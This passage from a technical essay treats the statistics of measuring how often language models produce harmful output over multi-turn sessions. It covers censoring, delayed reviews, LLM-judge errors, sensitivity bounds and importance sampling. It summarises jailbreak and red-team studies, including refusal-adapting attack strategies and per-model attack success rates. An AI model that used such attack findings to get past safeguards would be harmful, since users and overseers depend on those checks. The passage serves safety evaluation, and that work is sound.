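| Model | Indeterminate | Unsafe, as published | Unsafe, Indeterminate left out | Unsafe, Indeterminate counted as unsafe |
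|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 4% | 4.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 22% | 22.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 58% | 61.1% | 63% |

The choice has the largest relative effect on the safest model, which had as many runs with unknown outcomes as with unsafe outcomes. The published rates also call for some caution. The paper lists Llama-3.3-70B as completing 97% of harmless tasks and needlessly refusing 10%, but by its definitions these are separate shares of the same runs, so they should not total more than 100%.

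Censoring a run at the turn where it broke off is better than any of the three alternatives. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 11% when runs stopped after four turns and 22% over full runs, so a run that breaks off after the fourth turn covers only about half of the risk. Counting it as not unsafe assumes that the missing turns would have been safe, and leaving it out discards the evidence from the first four.

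Censoring still assumes that breakdowns are unrelated to risk, which is doubtful here. The average number of tool calls per run ranged from 4.5 for one type of attack to 23 for another, and any call can fail. Attacks that combined several tools also had the highest unsafe rate for every model. The runs that broke off may therefore have been riskier than average, and an analyst should at least compare them with completed runs under the same type of attack. Repeating a broken run until it finishes doesn't solve the problem, because it favours runs with few tool calls.

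### Late verdicts

User reports and human reviews can take weeks to arrive. Until then, a harmful session looks harmless, so the newest sessions look safest. In the next table, an operator has 10,000 sessions a week, and reviewers eventually confirm harm in 80 of them.

| Age of the sessions | Confirmed so far | Apparent rate | Share of confirmations that arrive by this age | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
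| 1 week | 40 | 0.40% | 50% | 80 |
| 2 weeks | 64 | 0.64% | 80% | 80 |
| 3 weeks | 80 | 0.80% | 100% | 80 |

The apparent rate has halved in two weeks, although the product has not changed. The correction divides the 40 confirmed cases by the share of confirmations expected by now, 0.5, to give 80. It works like a censoring weight, but adjusts for late verdicts instead of users leaving. It also doubles the random error. A count of 40 is compatible with an expected number between about 29 and 54, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 57 to 109.

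The correction assumes that confirmation delays are stable. Forty cases confirmed within a week imply a total of 50 if the operator has hired reviewers and 80% of confirmations now arrive that quickly, but 160 if a backlog has cut the share to 25%. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the newest week's count alone whether harm has risen or reviewing has become faster.

*Estimation for multistate models subject to reporting delays and incomplete event adjudication* (Buchardt, Furrer and Sandqvist, 2023) studies the same problem in disability insurance, where people report claims late and the insurer takes time to decide them. The simplest remedy it describes is to leave out the most recent data, covering a period longer than the longest delay. In the example, the operator would use only sessions at least three weeks old. This avoids the bias, but a jailbreak that began spreading last week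 would not affect the estimate until the first sessions using it were three weeks old.

Reports still awaiting a decision need separate treatment. Suppose users have reported 300 sessions, and reviewers have decided 200 and confirmed harm in 60. Applying the same 30% rate to the other 100 gives a total of 90 harmful sessions. But reviewers may settle the obvious cases first. If they confirm harm in only 10% of the remaining reports, the total is 70. Buchardt and colleagues warn about this bias, and note that it does not arise when a committee meets occasionally and decides all outstanding cases at once, because the delay then doesn't depend on the case. An operator could get the same protection by reviewing reports in random order.

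No correction for delay can recover harm that nobody ever reports.

### How false alarms add up

Judges make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Suppose the true hazard is 0.1% at every turn, sensitivity is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The measured hazard is

0.1% × 90% + 99.9% × 1% = 1.089%

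Over ten turns, the true risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 1.0%, but the measured risk is

1 − (1 − 0.01089)¹⁰ = 10.4%

A judge that classifies 99% of responses correctly has overstated the risk tenfold, because a ten-turn session gives it ten chances to raise a false alarm and the first flag counts as the event. Of 1,000 such sessions, the judge would flag about 104, but only about 9 of those flags would fall on a harmful response. *Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios*, a paper on influenza vaccines, describes the same structure: false events can recur, follow-up ends at the first recorded event, and the data do not show whether that event was real.

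When harm is this rare, catching more of it barely changes the measured risk. Perfect sensitivity would raise the measured risk from 10.4% to 10.5%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower it to 1.9%. Missed events can matter more when events are common. In simulations of cancer progression, *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints* found that missing half of all progressions made the measured median time to progression 13 months too long. A false-alarm rate of 20% made it 6.4 months too short, and both errors together made it 4.8 months too long. The errors partly cancelled, but only because of the rates chosen.

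False alarms also make models look more alike. If two models have hazards of 0.1% and 0.2%, the same judge would produce measured hazards of 1.09% and 1.18%, so the second would appear only 8% higher, although it is really twice as high. Wang and colleagues found a similar shrinkage in a study of blood sugar and Alzheimer's disease in 1,955 people. Hazard ratios calculated without correcting for diagnostic errors were closer to 1 than most of the corrected ones, and their confidence intervals were too narrow.

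Measured changes over a session also shrink. With the hazards of 1%, 2% and 5% from the worked table, this judge would measure 1.9%, 2.8% and 5.4%, so a fivefold rise would appear roughly threefold.

### Correcting with a human-checked sample

If people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, the analyst can estimate both error rates and solve for the true hazard:

hazard = (measured hazard − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

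In the example, this gives the correct rate, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. The analyst applies the formula at each turn and then multiplies the survival probabilities as usual. *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation* extends the approach to competing events and finds it unbiased in simulations when the error rates are known. Its example is an HIV programme in which many deaths go unreported, so patients who died can appear to have left care. A chat log has the same problem when the judge misses a harmful output and the user then leaves.

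In practice, error rates have to be estimated, and when harm is rare, small errors in those estimates change the formula's result a lot. If people check 1,000 harmless responses, they should find about 10 false alarms but could easily find 8 or 12. With 8, the estimated ten-turn risk is 3.2% instead of 1.0%. With 12, the estimated hazard is negative.

Having reviewers check the judge's flags works much better. In 1,000 sessions of ten turns, the judge flags about 109 of the 10,000 responses, and reviewers confirm 9. A session with a false alarm goes back into the at-risk set, and the judge reads its remaining turns. The estimated risk is then 0.9%.

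The judge missed one of the ten harmful responses, which is still among the about 9,900 unflagged ones. A random check of 1,000 of these would have only a 10% chance of including it. The operator can improve the odds by checking responses with borderline scores more often, then weighting the results, as in the random follow-up of departed users.

The checked cases also have to resemble the unchecked ones. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, only 148 people had the autopsy that confirms the disease, and 30% of them had been diagnosed with dementia, compared with 20% of the others. Similarly, an operator whose reviewers read only sessions that drew complaints learns only how accurate the judge is on those sessions.

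### Errors that repeat within a session

The formula treats errors on different turns as independent, but turns in one session share a topic, a style and a user. A judge that mistakes a crime novelist's questions for a real plot at the second turn will probably do so again at the third.

At the extreme, suppose the 1% false-alarm rate comes entirely from 1% of sessions, in which the judge flags every turn. The false-alarm rate per response is unchanged, but the measured ten-turn risk is 1.9% instead of 10.4%, because repeated false alarms in one session count only once. The correction now fails because the misread sessions leave the at-risk set after the first turn. The measured hazard then drops to 0.09%, and subtracting a 1% false-alarm rate gives a hazard of about −1%. Reviewers should therefore check whole sessions rather than single responses drawn from many sessions.

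Misses can also repeat. The method that Wang and colleagues use allows for doctors missing a disease at one visit and diagnosing it at a later one, because the disease persists. A harmful output lasts one turn, and the next response may be harmless. Even if more harmful outputs follow, a judge that accepted the first because the user framed it as fiction may accept the rest.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and err independently, a majority vote would lower the rate to 0.03%. If the same responses mislead all three, the rate stays at 1%.

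### How accurate judges are

Published figures on judges come from very different tasks. In a conference version of *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score responses in 15 attack conversations from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of two people on responses in ten languages. Topol and Talokar and colleagues also checked the judges in their jailbreak tests against human judgments.

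| Study | What the judge decided | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues | Score from 1 to 5, 112 responses | Other LLM judges | Identical scores 41%, 52% and 60% of the time, depending on the pair |
| Topol | Level of compliance, 749 non-benign cases | Human labels | 76.5% agreement, 17.1% disagreement, 6.4% inconclusive |
| Talokar and colleagues | Whether the agent completed a step of the harmful plan, 260 samples | Human annotators | Precision 0.99, recall 0.94 |
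| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | Harmful or not | Two human evaluators | 93.2% and 96.6% agreement |

Most of the disagreements behind *ADVERSA*'s low agreement figures were between a hard refusal and a soft one, neither of which counts as a jailbreak, so the figures overstate how often the judges disagreed about harm. The three judges were unanimous on all four jailbreaks. Still, Owiredu-Ashley reports that in several other rounds the median of the three scores prevented a false positive or false negative that a single judge would have produced.

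Replacing a judge with one that usually agrees with it can also change the measured rate by a large amount. In the multilingual study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with the original judge on 94% of harmful-or-not verdicts, but using it instead raised the measured jailbreak rate of GPT-4o mini from 6.6% to 9.7%.

Topol does not say how many of his judge's disagreements were false alarms, which matters a great deal for his more robust models. Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 each received more than 500 verdicts, and he recorded six and four jailbreaks, respectively. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce at least five false jailbreaks per model, so all of the recorded ones could be errors. But so few flags in so many responses suggest that the judge rarely flagged a plain refusal as a jailbreak, so the 17.1% from the harder test set probably does not apply.

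Talokar and colleagues report a precision of 0.99, meaning that 99% of the judge's positive verdicts were correct. At fixed error rates, precision falls as positives become rarer. If half of the 260 samples were positive, the judge wrongly flagged about 1% of the negative ones. With the same error rates in live traffic where 0.1% of responses are harmful, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

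Accuracy also depends on the evidence the judge has. When Asif and colleagues judged agents only by their final response, they missed 22% of the unsafe runs. An LLM judge combined with automatic checks of what the tools had done missed 3%. These percentages treat the benchmark's final labels as correct, and those labels draw on the same evidence, so the real miss rate may be higher.

### Turns without an attack

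A correct verdict can be weak evidence about a safeguard if the attacker has stopped seeking harmful output. The attacker in *ADVERSA* was a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to write harmful requests. In preliminary runs of 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley found that after about 15 turns the attacker's messages began to drop its goal and copy the target model's friendly tone. By turns 20 to 30, they were thanking the target for its insights.

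The responses to such messages are harmless, and a survival analysis would count them as turns the model survived. But nobody was attacking, so the session was no longer at risk in the intended sense. If half of the remaining attackers have drifted by the sixteenth turn, the measured hazard is half the hazard under a real attack, and the model seems to have become more resistant.

Owiredu-Ashley cut the main test to ten rounds and told the attacker to stay on its objective, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. The attacker still refused to write an attack in 3 of the 41 rounds against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those rounds produced no response, so they do not belong in the denominator.

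Of the 15 conversations, three ended in a jailbreak in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11, scores settled towards refusal by the later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley considers this consistent with models recognising a persistent attacker, but an attacker losing focus could produce the same pattern.

A tester can check for drift by having a judge read the attacker's messages as well as the responses, and can then count only the turns that contain a real attempt. Censoring a conversation when the attacker drifts can bias the estimate. Long, polite refusals may cause the drift, in which case censoring removes the conversations where the model was most resistant and the estimated hazard is too high.

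People in live logs also change the subject. Someone may ask for help with a scam, get a refusal and spend the next ten turns on holiday plans. Those turns belong in the at-risk set if the operator is estimating the share of sessions that turn harmful, because they are part of how people use the product, but not if the operator is estimating how well the safeguard withstands repeated attempts.

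## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Better verdicts improve the record of turns that took place, but most sessions in the worked table stopped before the third turn. An operator cannot tell from the log whether those sessions were riskier than the ones that continued. The operator can still calculate how much the estimated harmful-output rate depends on any difference in risk.

### The range without any assumption

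In the worked table, 30 of the 1,000 sessions turned harmful and 700 ended when the user left. If nobody had left and the filter had stayed on, the three-turn risk could have been anywhere from 3.0% (30/1,000), if none of those 700 sessions had produced harmful output, to 73% (730/1,000), if all of them had.

For the risk without a filter, the outcomes of the 80 sessions blocked after the first or second turn are also unknown, which raises the upper limit to 81%. If the filter stops messages before the model responds, the 20 sessions blocked at the third turn also have no verdict for that turn, which raises the limit to 83%.

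*Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions* (Peterson, 1976) derives limits of this kind for competing risks. They are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or an assumption. They widen quickly over a session. At the first turn, every session has a verdict and the risk is exactly 1.0%. Without a filter, the range is 2.0% to 51% by the second turn and 3.0% to 81% by the third.

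Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the width with a simpler case of missing data, where nothing is known about the missing outcomes and the range is as wide as the share that is missing. Here, 780 of 1,000 outcomes are missing, so the range spans 78 percentage points. A million sessions with the same proportions of departures and blocks would give the same range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that the only remedy is better data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes.

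The lower limit is informative, even though many statisticians consider ranges like this too wide to be useful. It rules out a three-turn risk below 3.0% in these sessions. The upper limit of 81% assumes that every session that stopped after one harmless turn would have turned harmful within two more, compared with about 7% of those that continued.

An experiment can narrow the range without any assumption about who leaves. Manski gives an example in which three clinicians' records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for the chance of survival. If the true chance is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

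An operator could do something similar by randomly giving some users a version that restores dropped connections. If 5% of sessions in that version turn harmful and 30% end when the user leaves, the risk if nobody left is between 5% and 35%. That risk should be the same in both versions, provided that the change affects only departures, so this range can replace the much wider one of 3% to 73%.

### Varying the hazard after a session stops

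Slud and Rubinstein proposed a way to examine assumptions between independence and the worst case. Let k be the hazard that stopped sessions would have faced at a turn, divided by the hazard among sessions still running. Kaplan–Meier assumes that k is 1. A k of 2 means that stopped sessions would have been twice as likely as those still running to become harmful at each later turn.

In the table, 490 sessions stopped without harm after the first turn and 290 after the second. If k is 2, their hazards are 4% at the second turn and 10% at the third. The expected number of additional harmful sessions is

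490 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.90) + 290 × 0.10 = 66.6 + 29.0 = 95.6

Adding the 30 observed cases gives 125.6 in 1,000, or 12.6%. The next table repeats this for other values, treating departures and blocks alike.

| k | Added from the 490 | Added from the 290 | Three-turn risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 7.3 | 5.4% |
| 1 | 33.8 | 14.5 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 66.6 | 29.0 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 159.3 | 72.5 | 26.2% |

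Each increase of 1 in k adds a little under five percentage points to the risk. At k = 20, the third-turn hazard in stopped sessions reaches 100% and the risk reaches its worst case of 81%.

Restricting k to a modest range can narrow the bounds considerably. In Slud and Rubinstein's heart data, about a third of the 167 patients were censored. Without assumptions, the bounds on survival to 51 months were 17% and 43%. Assuming k was between 0.5 and 2 narrowed them to 26% and 36%.

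Using a single k for all stopped sessions is a crude assumption. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, let the value depend on why observation stopped, and set it to 1 for people who reached the end of the study. In a chat log, sessions blocked by a working filter should have a k well above 1, while sessions that users leave satisfied may have a k below 1. With a k of 5 for blocked sessions and 1 for user departures, the risk in the table is 9.7%. With 5 and 0.5, it is 7.5%, close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate because the two deviations from independence nearly cancel.

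### The k at which a decision changes

An operator may find it easier to work backwards from a decision. Suppose a customer wants to run the model without a filter on similar requests, always for three turns, and the operator will agree only if the risk is below 10%. The risk per 1,000 sessions is

30 + 48.8k − 0.49k²

which reaches 100 when k is about 1.5. If stopped sessions were more than one and a half times as risky as the others, the operator should refuse.

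This is a tipping-point analysis. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) describes its use in two drug trials, evoke and evoke+, to vary the assumptions about missing data in two directions at once. The operator can likewise vary k separately for departures and blocks. If k is 1 for blocked sessions, the decision changes when k for departures reaches 1.5. If k is 5 for blocked sessions, the decision changes when k for departures reaches 1.1.

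Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. With only 1,000 sessions, the 95% interval at k = 1 extends to 11.0%, so the operator could not be confident of meeting the 10% limit even if departures and blocks were unrelated to risk.

*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* suggests tipping points for researchers who struggle to specify a range. Somebody still has to decide afterwards whether a k of 1.5, for example, is plausible.

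Comparisons between models are often less sensitive to k than the rates themselves are. If a second model had half as many harmful outputs at every turn and the same numbers at risk, its three-turn risk at k = 1 would be 4.0%, compared with 7.8% for the first model. It would stay about half as risky whenever both models had the same k. But the two would be equally risky if k were 1 for the first model and 2.6 for the second, which could happen if the second model refuses more requests and drives away users who would have tried again. Jackson and colleagues similarly expect trial results to be most sensitive when k differs between treatment groups.

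Their example is an HIV-prevention trial with 821 women in Tanzania, in which follow-up ended early for 165 who became pregnant and 142 who lost contact. They tried values of k from 0.05 to about 22,000. Younger women had a higher risk of infection throughout this range, but the evidence that drinking alcohol predicted infection weakened as k rose. A reader can therefore trust the finding about age without knowing k.

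### Defending a range for k

Continuing a random sample of stopped sessions provides the most direct evidence about k. In the earlier example, 6 of 45 continued sessions (13.3%) turned harmful, which corresponds to a k of about 2, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 4.1. With 24 harmful outputs in 180 continued sessions, the interval narrows to about 1.3 to 2.8. If that range applied to all stopped sessions, the three-turn risk would be between 9% and 16%. The quality of this evidence depends on how realistically the simulated users continue the conversations.

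When there is no follow-up, Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the recorded characteristics of people who left and people who stayed. In the two-group example, where persistent users face ten times the hazard of casual users, k depends on who leaves. If 50% of casual users and no persistent users leave after the first turn, k at the second turn is 0.26. If only persistent users leave, k is 5.1. If 50% of casual users and 40% of persistent users leave, k is 0.8.

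If the operator has already weighted the sessions by recorded characteristics, k needs to cover only the differences that remain between similar sessions. That may justify a narrower range, but not always. In one version of the refusal example, the 85 users who left after a refusal faced a hazard of 1% and the 15 who stayed faced 20%, so k was 0.05 even among users who had all been refused.

Jackson and colleagues recommend asking subject experts for a range, or trying a wide one when that is impossible. An operator that wants a low published rate has a reason to choose a low range, so it should fix the range before seeing the results, preferably with outside reviewers.

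Any such range is a judgement, and an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing k. An analyst who reports only 7.8% has also made a judgement, that k is exactly 1, and readers may not notice it. Manski argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A table of results for many values of k lets readers who disagree about departures use the same log.

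A range can also support a decision directly. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice in hindsight. Suppose an extra check would prevent all harmful outputs but would itself be as bad as harm in 10% of sessions. If k is between 0.5 and 2, the risk is between 5.4% and 12.6%. Adding the check could then be worse than omitting it by at most 4.6 percentage points, while omitting it could be worse by at most 2.6, so minimax regret favors omitting it. If k could be as high as 5, omitting the check could be worse by 16.2 points, and minimax regret favors adding it.

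### When nothing harmful happens

If a log contains no harmful outputs, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of risk is zero, and the usual variance formula also gives zero. The resulting interval has no width, however few sessions the log contains.

A better limit starts from the chance of seeing nothing. If the hazard is h and n independent sessions are at risk, the chance of no harmful output is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the hazard at which this chance is 5%:

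h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) works through an example at 99% confidence, for which the two-sided limit is about 5.3/n.

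For the hazard at a given turn, n is the number of sessions still at risk at that turn. If 500 of 10,000 sessions reach the tenth turn and none turns harmful there, the upper limit on the hazard at that turn is 0.6%. Using all 10,000 sessions would give 0.03%, which is twenty times too low.

If no session turns harmful at any turn, 0.6% is also the upper limit for the risk over all ten turns, because at least 500 sessions were at risk at every turn. This again assumes that departures are unrelated to risk. Without that assumption, the 9,500 sessions that stopped early could all have turned harmful, and the upper limit is at least 95%.

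Any multiple of zero is zero, so the operator can apply k to the upper limit instead. If the hazard at the tenth turn could be as high as 0.6% in the 500 sessions still running and k is 5, it could be as high as 3% in the other 9,500. The average over all 10,000 could then be as high as 2.9%.

Small tests often miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would complete a 520-prompt test with no failures 59% of the time. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. A published "0%" is even harder to interpret without the number of attempts, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that it may not mean exactly zero failures.

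### Estimating rare failures with an unsafe version of the model

When direct sampling would take too long, a tester can use importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model's possible responses to a fixed query.

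They first make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity while it writes. They sample responses from this version and weight each one by

w = probability of the response under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses divided by the total number of responses. For example, if 50 of 500 responses are harmful and each is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, each has a weight of 0.001 and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%. Direct sampling would need about 10,000 responses to produce one harmful response on average.

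They tested five open models on 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks. The table shows how many queries got at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response per query | 10,000 responses per query |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the queries even if no response were harmful, so some of the responses counted as harmful may be false alarms. The low figure for OLMo 3 suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower than that on at least some models.

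Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excluded queries for which direct sampling found no harm, so it did not test the method's accuracy on the rarest failures.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways without trying to make them more dangerous. One rewrite raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds when users ask the same thing differently.

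They also used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But the random split put rewrites of almost every original query in both groups, so this was easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the tests covered only single responses. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend it to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from each turn. A few conversations could then dominate the estimate, as sessions with very large censoring weights can.

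Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come without a guarantee of accuracy. Their alternative method searches for harmful responses to one prompt and adds up the exact probability that the model produces each one. If the judge is right, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. A low total does not prove that the model is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

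Newer methods relax some of these requirements. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no unsafe version of the model, because it samples from the original and spends more effort on partial responses that seem likely to become harmful. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to the tested model's weights. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used excessive resources, but the prompts came from an artificial distribution.

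### Certificates for whole conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, estimate risk in multi-turn conversations. Their framework, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful goals (28 chemical or biological, 40 cybercrime). Each goal has 100 related questions and a rule for drawing random sequences of them. The tester runs 50 conversations per goal and rule, has GPT-4o judge the responses, and calculates an exact 95% interval for the chance of a catastrophic response.

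The next table shows the median limits across the cybercrime goals for two of the four rules. One draws questions at random and sometimes adds jailbreak text. The other adapts to the model's refusals.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreak text | Adapting to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
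| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The lower limits are strong evidence that several of these models, all from 2024 or 2025, were unsafe under such attacks. The upper limits are much weaker evidence of safety. Nova Premier had no failures in 50 conversations, and its upper limit of 7.1% is the lowest possible with that many conversations. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each goal and rule.

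The medians describe a typical goal, and the risk for a particular goal may be much higher. Each interval also has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so among 40 goals, one or two intervals might miss it.

The certificate covers only conversations drawn by the chosen rule. For Claude Sonnet 4, changing only the rule raised the lower limit from 2.8% to 19.5%. Live users choose their own questions, and some leave after a refusal. To apply such a result to them, an operator would have to show that the rule produces conversations like theirs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops similar certificates for AI agents, warns that they depend on assumptions about how results carry over to other settings, and that the audits do not test those assumptions.
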